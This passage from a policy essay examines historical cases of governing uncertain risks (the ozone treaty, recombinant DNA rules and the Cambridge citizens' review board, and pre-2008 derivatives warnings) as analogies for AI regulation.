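Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and the public reacted before the federal government did. After newspapers and television reported the theory, many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. By some accounts, demand for aerosols fell by more than half. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays.

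The boycott shows that ordinary people will sometimes act on a theoretical danger, though in this case they had to give up very little. They already knew the product, the alternatives were on the same shelf, and some were cheaper. They could switch deodorants without having to judge competing models of the stratosphere. Consumers did much less about CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and the factories that cleaned circuit boards, where they had no easy alternative or did not know the gases were there.

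Federal regulators followed in 1978 with a ban on CFCs in nearly all aerosols. They knew by then that the gases reached the stratosphere and that the chemistry worked in principle, but they had no observations of ozone loss. In a 1976 report, the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2 to 20 percent. Congress had dealt with this uncertainty in 1977 by allowing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on harm it could "reasonably" anticipate, without waiting for proof.

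This is a counterexample to the view that democracies ignore abstract risks. The government imposed a cost because of a forecast, although the boycott had already made it small. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar restrictions, while most other producing countries did little or nothing.

### Why progress stalled after 1980

In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, but the incoming Reagan administration did not pursue them. The aerosol ban had removed the most familiar source of CFCs, and with it much of the public's interest. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped researching substitutes at about the same time.

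The science also seemed to become less alarming. The National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates in their models. A minister who followed the experts closely would have had good reason to worry less. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its 1974 level again.

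In the international talks, each side proposed controls that would mainly burden the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban aerosols, which they had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own producers were nowhere near reaching. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring and to keep talking, but did not require them to cut anything.

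### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by around 40 percent since the 1970s. NASA's satellites then showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent.

No model had predicted this. The experts had identified the right chemical but badly misjudged how it would damage the ozone layer. The theory of 1974 implied a gradual loss of a few percent, mostly at high altitudes, whereas the British team had found a sudden collapse at lower altitudes in one region every spring.

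The missing part was the extreme cold. Each winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form inside it, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine, which rapidly destroys ozone.

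Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists attributed the hole to changes in winds, and others to the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying from Punta Arenas in southern Chile that month, and their results, released two weeks after the signing, showed that ozone inside the polar vortex was lowest almost exactly where chlorine monoxide was highest.

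The negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic ozone hole aside and argued from the older theory of slow global loss. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later maintained that the hole had little influence on the talks. That may be true of the delegates' discussions, but the discovery had put the ozone layer back in the news and probably had some influence on the governments that sent them. The hole was the most dramatic evidence they had, and they signed the treaty without knowing what had caused it.

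### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of listed chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators. It also weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, so a country could choose which CFCs to cut first as long as the weighted total fell.

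The original schedule was moderate. Industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level and, by the end of the 1990s, to 50 percent. Developing countries that used little had ten more years to comply. For halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, the treaty required only a freeze.

Trade rules penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members and later could not export to them, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. This removed much of the advantage an outsider might have gained by producing CFCs while others stopped.

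Poorer countries objected strongly because rich countries had caused most of the problem and now wanted them to pay for more expensive refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries joined soon afterwards. A committee of member governments runs the fund, while UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

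The treaty also lets members correct it as they learn more. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on where industry can replace the chemicals. Members can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members changed the 50 percent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries.

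Many companies replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The treaty system does not always run smoothly. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The treaty's technology panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the previous three-year package had been a record $965 million. At the same meeting the panels showed that the air contained more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries'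 reports could account for. Members requested more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

According to the Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Those already in the air will take decades to break down. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has dropped by about a third since it peaked around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

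The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world if current policies continued. The assessment panel has since released the executive summary of its next report, and the full version is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (November 2026) reported that researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

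The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Scientists attribute the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex that year. According to Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level.

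A more serious concern is a gap in the treaty, which does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, show that this assumption no longer holds. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6 percent now escapes, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the study. At that rate, recovery at middle latitudes would come about seven years later, around 2073. (The earlier date implied here is 2066, and not the 2040 that the assessment gives for most of the world. The study probably refers to chlorine returning to its 1980 level, which takes longer than the ozone itself.)

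### Rival explanations of the success

About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to count and few owners to persuade. The small number of producers explains why the treaty was easy to enforce. It is a weaker explanation for why countries signed it, since the same companies had resisted controls for a decade.

DuPont's change of position helps explain the timing of the treaty. In 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful, then spent years disputing the evidence. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. No new finding had settled whether CFCs were harmful, but DuPont had reason to expect American regulation, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. It may also have hoped to lead the market for substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue,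 so it could afford to lose them. Commercial interest explains less of what DuPont did in March 1988. Early that month its chairman wrote to three senators to reject a rapid phase-out. Within weeks an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The availability of substitutes explains less than it first appears to. Replacing the propellant in a spray can was simple, but in 1987 nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs in car air conditioners or for many of those used to clean electronics. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but producers said these would take years to test and would cost more, so they had no reason to build the plants while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The treaty gave them a reason by limiting CFCs, so substitutes were partly a result of the limit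 and not only a cause of it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts most weight on American self-interest. The EPA estimated that carrying out the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion even if no other country had acted. Reducing CFCs was therefore worthwhile for the United States whatever others did, which removes much of the usual difficulty of reaching a global agreement. Much of the benefit would have gone to people not yet born, which counts against the idea that officials always ignore future generations.

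Sunstein's account doesn't explain why the same government did so little between 1980 and 1985, or why European governments, which were less convinced, eventually signed. An estimate like the EPA's also requires an accepted theory of how many cancers each ton of CFCs causes. Officials could argue about the number, but they had a method for calculating it.

Skin cancer probably made the calculation persuasive. A change in the stratosphere is hard to picture, but most people know someone who has had a growth removed. Ronald Reagan had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. When newspapers reported in 1987 that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty, the ridicule helped the treaty's supporters, and Reagan sided with them that summer.

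One success cannot show which of these conditions was necessary. The case fits the conditions Jacobs found behind long-term pension reforms fairly well, mainly because the best-organised industry group had come to accept the policy. But it did so only after consumers, environmental groups and regulators had spent years making the alternative look worse.

### A limit that outsiders could measure

Of the four jobs a government might do, states mainly handled enforcement. They also paid for much of the atmospheric science. Companies found most of the substitutes, and officials did not have to judge which refrigerant was most promising.

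Yet governments in 1987 had no complete solution to enforce. They set a numerical limit and left industry to find ways of meeting it, some of which did not exist yet. This weakens the LessWrong sceptic's claim that governments can help only after researchers have solved the core of a problem. It supports the sceptic's other claim, that governments need a clear standard, because the treaty depended on being able to tell whether chlorine levels were falling.

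Outsiders could check compliance with the treaty even when a country's own figures were wrong. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government moved against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

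Treaties that limit computing chips would copy this part of the design, and even fewer companies train the most capable AI models than made CFCs. But a limit on misalignment itself could not be checked with anything like an air sample.

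## Recombinant DNA and the citizens' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists in California found an easy way to do this in the early 1970s, and others soon warned that it might create new diseases, though no accident had happened. The danger was even more abstract than the loss of ozone, because Molina and Rowland could write down the reaction they feared, while nobody could say which hybrid organism would hurt people, or how.

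Scientists acted first, pausing some of their own experiments and helping the federal government write safety rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stopped some recombinant DNA research and asked a panel of residents whether those rules were good enough. The panel is the best-known case of lay people judging a technical risk on which experts disagreed. MIRI listed recombinant DNA among possible analogies to AI.

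### Joining DNA from different species

The new technique relied on EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. Researchers at Stanford found in 1972 that it leaves "sticky" ends, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Any two pieces of DNA cut by this enzyme will stick together, whatever species they come from. A typical experiment went as follows:

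1. Cut the DNA of one organism with the enzyme.
2. Use the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome.
3. Mix the two, so that some of the rings close again with a foreign piece inside.
4. Put the rings into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA each time they divide.

Biologists could now make many copies of a single gene and study it. They also hoped to get bacteria to produce useful substances such as human insulin.

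Their usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Most scientists thought the laboratory strain, K-12, could no longer survive outside the laboratory, but it might pass its new genes to hardier relatives. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

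Some evidence about SV40 already existed because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine. Several million people had received the vaccine, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring about SV40 itself but provided little evidence about hybrids that did not exist yet.

The field's safety habits were another concern. Peterson (2010) notes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. Some worked with viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes.

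### A pause, a conference and a set of rules

In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a small committee. In July 1974 the committee asked colleagues throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

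About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. About 60 came from outside the United States, and 16 journalists attended. David Baltimore of MIT told the participants that for this discussion the hazards mattered more than the benefits, and that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. On the last day they agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

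NIH turned this principle into detailed rules, released on 23 June 1976, that combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. P3 required safety cabinets and air pressure that kept air flowing inwards. Biological containment depended on the bacterium used. EK1 was the standard K-12 strain, and EK2 was a strain that researchers had crippled so that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals or people.

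The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a combination of the two. Random fragments of monkey DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, partly because monkeys might carry viruses that infect humans. Fragments of frog DNA usually needed only P2 with EK2. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had co-signed the 1973 appeal to the Academy, admitted that these assignments rested on judgement and consensus. Apart from certain experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance, she said, scientists still did not know whether the technique could produce a hazardous organism. Her account appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

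Nobody could test whether an unknown hybrid was dangerous, so the rules set requirements that an inspector could check, such as the air pressure in a room or the number of crippled bacteria that survived. It helped that bacteria cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. As with the ozone treaty, officials had something to enforce before researchers had settled the main scientific question.

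NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke its guidelines. Singer considered this a powerful threat, and said that some researchers had destroyed material that Asilomar had permitted but NIH did not. But the guidelines did not cover private companies that took no federal money.

### The hearings in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to convert part of its biology building into a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), several Harvard biologists then opposed the laboratory on safety grounds, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to a review of the plans. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of the mayor's secretaries noticed it.

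The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, knew little about molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. His political base was industrial East Cambridge, where people lived close to factories and had seldom had a say in where those factories were built. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. He had political reasons for taking on the university, but he was also raising a serious question about who would bear the risk.

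The council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. In a recording included in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. He asked them whether scientists ever had accidents or showed poor judgement, and whether a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most densely populated cities. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean said he would sympathise with Vellucci's position.

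Vellucci had hoped for a two-year ban, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Experiments at the two lower levels could continue. The council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months.

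### The review board

The council also called for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different walks of life as its members. In his letter announcing them, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists, which would hardly have been impartial, because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and most of them already had a view.

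Sullivan named nine people. The health commissioner, who was to chair the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four women and four men:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who became chairman
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the board of directors of a Catholic hospital
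- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a nurse and social worker

They were laypeople in the sense that none of them did this research or stood to gain from it. But the board's eight voting members included people with relevant knowledge, such as a specialist in infection, a nurse and an engineer.

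The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory designs, and answer questions from residents. The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, who knew how people behaved in the lab. The board cross-examined both supporters and opponents of the research.

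Krimsky's note, printed with Park and Thacher (1977) in *Dealing With Experts*, described how the panel assessed the experts. Some scientists claimed the research was practically free of risk. The members noticed that many of these claims rested on analogy, deductions from evolutionary theory or a small amount of data. They also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. To make these judgments, they had to ask what a claim was based on and whether the evidence matched the situation in which people would rely on it, but they did not have to settle a dispute in molecular biology.

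Scheffler reports that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that test would have stopped the research, since even Singer could not say whether the hazard existed. The members seem instead to have asked whether stricter precautions would make the remaining risk acceptable, and they agreed unanimously that the precautions would.

### What Cambridge added to the federal rules

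The council received the report on 5 January 1977. Vellucci tried to extend the ban by 90 days and lost, though the council agreed to 30. A month later his attempt at a total ban failed too, and he joined the rest of the council in voting 9–0 for the law that let the work resume. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including private companies, and added these requirements:

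- Every institution had to write a manual of procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outside member approved by the city's health board.
- All P3 experiments had to use at least an EK2 organism.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
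- They had to try to detect organisms that survived in or escaped through their workers, for instance by monitoring the workers' gut bacteria.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more containment than P3 with EK2.
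- If NIH later relaxed its containment levels, the city committee had to approve the affected experiments itself.
- Laboratories doing P2 or P3 work had to be free of rodents and insects.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the facility.

Most of the technical additions came from the board, and the council added others. The board also wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers so that doctors could look for diseases that took years to appear.

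Time's *Doomsday* (1977) called the Cambridge rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, while Park and Thacher thought them significantly stricter. The difference did affect some researchers. Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that he wanted to do work that NIH allowed and Cambridge did not. Harvard's P3 laboratory was still unfinished, and Harvard biologists were looking for bench space elsewhere. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, but the complaints did not sway him. He wrote that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, that was a reason to create them.

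### What the citizens decided and what they left to specialists

Specialists had already designed the P3 laboratories and crippled bacteria and worked out which experiments belonged at which containment level. The board of residents decided how much additional protection the city wanted, who should monitor the laboratories, and whether NIH could loosen the rules without local consent.

The requirement to use EK2 organisms in every P3 experiment shows how much such a panel can do. Its members could not have built either barrier, but they could see that a weakened bacterium would still offer some protection if a worker made a mistake or the ventilation failed. Whether to require two strong barriers instead of one depends partly on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and biologists have no special authority on that question. The order to monitor workers' gut bacteria was a less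 successful rule, because it applied only as far as available technology allowed and the ordinance did not define that limit.

Krimsky thought the board showed that citizens could grasp a complex technical debate. Singer said in March 1977 that its report "must surely quiet doubts" about the public's ability to deal with such issues. But Krimsky was praising his own board, and Singer supported the research it had just approved. Scientists might have admired the panel less if it had recommended a ban. The later safety record isn't evidence that the extra rules were wise either, because it was equally good in places without them. The way the board worked is better evidence, because its members questioned both camps, found weak reasoning on the side they eventually supported, and reached a unanimous verdict that each camp could partly accept.

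Park and Thacher, who belonged to the left-wing group Science for the People, admired the board but doubted that other cities could easily repeat its success. That success depended on the city manager, Sullivan, who chose members with no ties to the universities, and on dissenting scientists living nearby who could challenge Harvard's experts. Sullivan selected the members himself, whereas later citizens' assemblies on AI have used lotteries. The members also spent about 100 hours on one fairly narrow question.

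That question left out most of what people found disturbing about genetic engineering. The board said in its report that the ethical issues went beyond its task, but it insisted that decisions about risk "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Park and Thacher wanted the board to also ask who would profit from the technology, though they conceded that a board under such scrutiny could hardly have done so alone.

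### Was Asilomar too narrow or too strict?

Critics make a similar complaint about Asilomar, where scientists set the agenda. Berg chose the final list of participants, and no organisations took part as such. The conference dealt with laboratory accidents and largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which had been among the public's main fears. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 passage from *The New York Times* that refers to armies of "obedient slaves".

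Singer defended the narrow scope, arguing that ethical questions about future uses deserved a debate among more people than a discussion of laboratory practice needed. There was also some reason to treat weapons separately. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states, took effect a month after Asilomar. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale, which a few more sessions at Asilomar would hardly have prevented.

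Keeping the discussion narrow also suited the scientists. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that they had feared "a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to making NIH the regulator, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH paid for most of the research, and Park and Thacher compared it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

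Other critics think the rules were stricter than the hazard required. Researchers have since done millions of experiments, and nobody has documented harm to public health from the technique. By the summer of 1977, most molecular biologists at one conference were already saying that the earlier warnings, including some of their own, had exaggerated the danger. NIH began to relax the guidelines soon afterwards and substantially revised them in December 1978.

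The good record shows that the hazard was small, but the people who wrote the rules could not have known that. Singer thought the slowdown was useful because it gave scientists time to collect results and reconsider the risks. Cambridge held up its riskier experiments for only about seven months, and most of the federal restrictions eased within a few years. A precaution that regulators can relax as evidence comes in is much easier to defend than one that stays in force regardless. The kind of lock-in that Dean Ball fears from bad AI rules did not happen here, mainly because NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress to amend a law.

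### Why Congress did not pass a law

In early 1977 a federal law seemed likely, and two groups that usually disagreed had reasons to want one. Critics of the research wanted rules that covered industry, while some drug companies and academic scientists hoped a national law would stop other towns from copying Cambridge.

The main bills differed on that point. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, and his bill let local governments set stricter rules. A House bill from Paul Rogers of Florida gave authority to the health secretary, whose department included NIH, and relied more on local biohazards committees. Industry and a federal task force wanted national rules to override local ones, which would have removed the power that Cambridge had just used.

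Scientists meanwhile campaigned against legislation. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that excessive regulation could shatter science. Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, as Xconomy recounts in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The effort died in a House committee, partly because its chairman and the head of the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other. By the end of 1978 NIH had loosened its rules and most specialists were less worried, so there was little pressure to try again.

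This was partly a sensible response to new evidence and partly luck. Congress would have been just as divided, and the two chairmen just as hostile, if the evidence had pointed the other way. No binding national rules applied to companies that took no federal grants, which left towns to regulate them.

### Fifty years later

For the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025, historians questioned its reputation as a purely American success of self-regulation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization also shaped guidelines on both sides of the ocean. *A Controversy On Tape* examines how recorded interviews with participants helped make Asilomar a myth of self-regulation and Cambridge a myth of public participation.

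Scheffler's reassessment is most relevant to whether local rules drove research away. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge, discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier, and helped to revive it. The company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives argued that in Cambridge the battle had already "been fought", while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. Genetics Institute, a rival, tried to settle in Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after about 200 residents came to a meeting and the town would not grant a permit. It moved to Cambridge in 1982.

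By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, many of them modelled on Cambridge's, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. An industry association offered towns a model ordinance, because banks and investors preferred strict, stable rules to the risk of a sudden public revolt. Vellucci also came to accept the industry. In 1982 he privately told the head of Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in the city.

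Scheffler's evidence shows convincingly that the rules did not stop the industry. The evidence that the rules helped it grow is weaker, because the two universities would have attracted companies anyway and California's industry flourished under looser local rules. Cambridge still requires biological laboratories to have safety committees, and in 2009 it extended its oversight to riskier infectious disease work that does not involve recombinant DNA. The City of Cambridge (2017) counted more than 130 biotechnology companies there and was still looking for residents to sit on their safety committees.

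## Derivatives before 2008: a warning that was overruled

Few Americans in the 1990s could have pictured the danger in over-the-counter derivatives the way the residents of Cambridge could picture a germ escaping from a laboratory. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a bond. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on those changes. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on public exchanges. They negotiate others privately, or "over the counter", so outsiders cannot see who owes what to whom.

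In the 1990s, Congress's auditors and a federal regulator warned about the private market in derivatives. More senior officials disagreed, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of it from regulation. Eight years later, the market helped turn a fall in American house prices into a worldwide financial crisis.

### How one seller can fail every buyer at once

The credit default swap was the contract that caused the most trouble. The buyer makes regular payments to the seller, and if a particular bond or loan defaults, the seller pays the buyer its face value. This resembles insurance, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives*, part of the official American inquiry into the crash, points out that the buyer did not have to own the bond and the seller did not have to set aside reserves.

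Suppose a company sells swaps on 100 bonds of $10 million each and charges 1 percent a year. It collects $10 million a year and has $50 million of its own, so it can pay for six defaults. Each bond has a 1 in 200 chance of defaulting in any year and is worthless if it does, so the company pays out an average of $5 million a year, half of what it collects.

Whether the company is safe depends on how the bonds are related:

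- If they default independently, the chance of seven or more defaults in one year is less than one in a million.
- If they all depend on the same thing, such as national house prices, they may all default together. About once in 200 years, the company would owe $1 billion and have $60 million. Each buyer would get 6 cents on the dollar.

The price of each swap, the risk of each bond and the average loss are the same in both cases. A careful buyer could study their own bond and find nothing wrong. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to know about the other 99 contracts, and in a private market only the seller has that information. A real seller can also fail before any bond defaults, because many contracts require it to hand over collateral when the bonds lose value.

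### The auditors' warning of 1994

People in finance noticed the danger early. In 1992 the magazine Institutional Investor called the derivatives market "a time bomb that could explode". It warned that derivatives could make a containable problem much worse, even if they had not caused it. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, bankers admitted that they did not fully understand the contracts.

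In May 1994, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 15 dealers handled much of the American over-the-counter derivatives business and had extensive ties to one another (GAO, 1994). If one of them suddenly failed, the losses could spread to the others and to banks with insured deposits, and taxpayers might have to pay for a bailout.

Federal officials examined banks and made them hold capital, meaning money of their own to absorb losses. Insurance companies and securities firms dealt in derivatives through affiliates that faced neither requirement. Between 1990 and 1992, derivatives business grew by 100 percent at insurance firms, compared with 41 percent at banks. An appendix to the study listed the 15 dealers, including the insurer American International Group (AIG).

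The GAO wanted Congress to put every major derivatives dealer under federal regulation. In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), its head, Bowsher, told a House subcommittee that the "existing patchwork quilt" of federal and state agencies could no longer regulate the industry well. Financial industry groups uniformly opposed legislation, according to *GAO Derivatives Report Raises Concerns About Foreign Exchange Implications* in *FX Markets*. *Regulating Derivatives* (1994), published in *Regulation*, argued that derivatives were no riskier than other financial activities. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan also opposed new laws, and none passed.

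Procter & Gamble lost heavily on derivatives in 1994, and Orange County in California went bankrupt. But the losses were confined to particular users, so they did not demonstrate the danger GAO had described. The follow-up notes to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) record that Congress never adopted the report's main recommendation. Six large securities firms had agreed to voluntary oversight, which, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe," had made action seem less urgent.

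### Brooksley Born's questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is a small federal agency that has overseen futures exchanges since the 1970s. In 1993 it exempted many privately negotiated derivatives from most of its rules. Brooksley Born, who chaired the agency from 1996 to 1999, wanted to reconsider that exemption.

Born raised the subject with other regulators in April 1998. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight published notes of the meeting in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, though nobody knows who took them or how exact they are. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, a former Goldman Sachs executive, reported that the "financial community" was "petrified". His deputy, Larry Summers, said many people thought Born's plan would be "disastrous for markets". Greenspan worried that trading would move to London. Rubin said he did not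 disagree with the substance of what Born was doing, but warned that if she asked for public comments, the Treasury would announce that her agency had no jurisdiction.

Born went ahead on 7 May with CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). In it, the agency asked whether the exemption still made sense and invited comments on capital, reporting, internal controls and clearing, in which a central body guarantees trades. It proposed no rules, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might even loosen its restrictions. Any new restrictions would come only after another round of comments and would apply only to future contracts.

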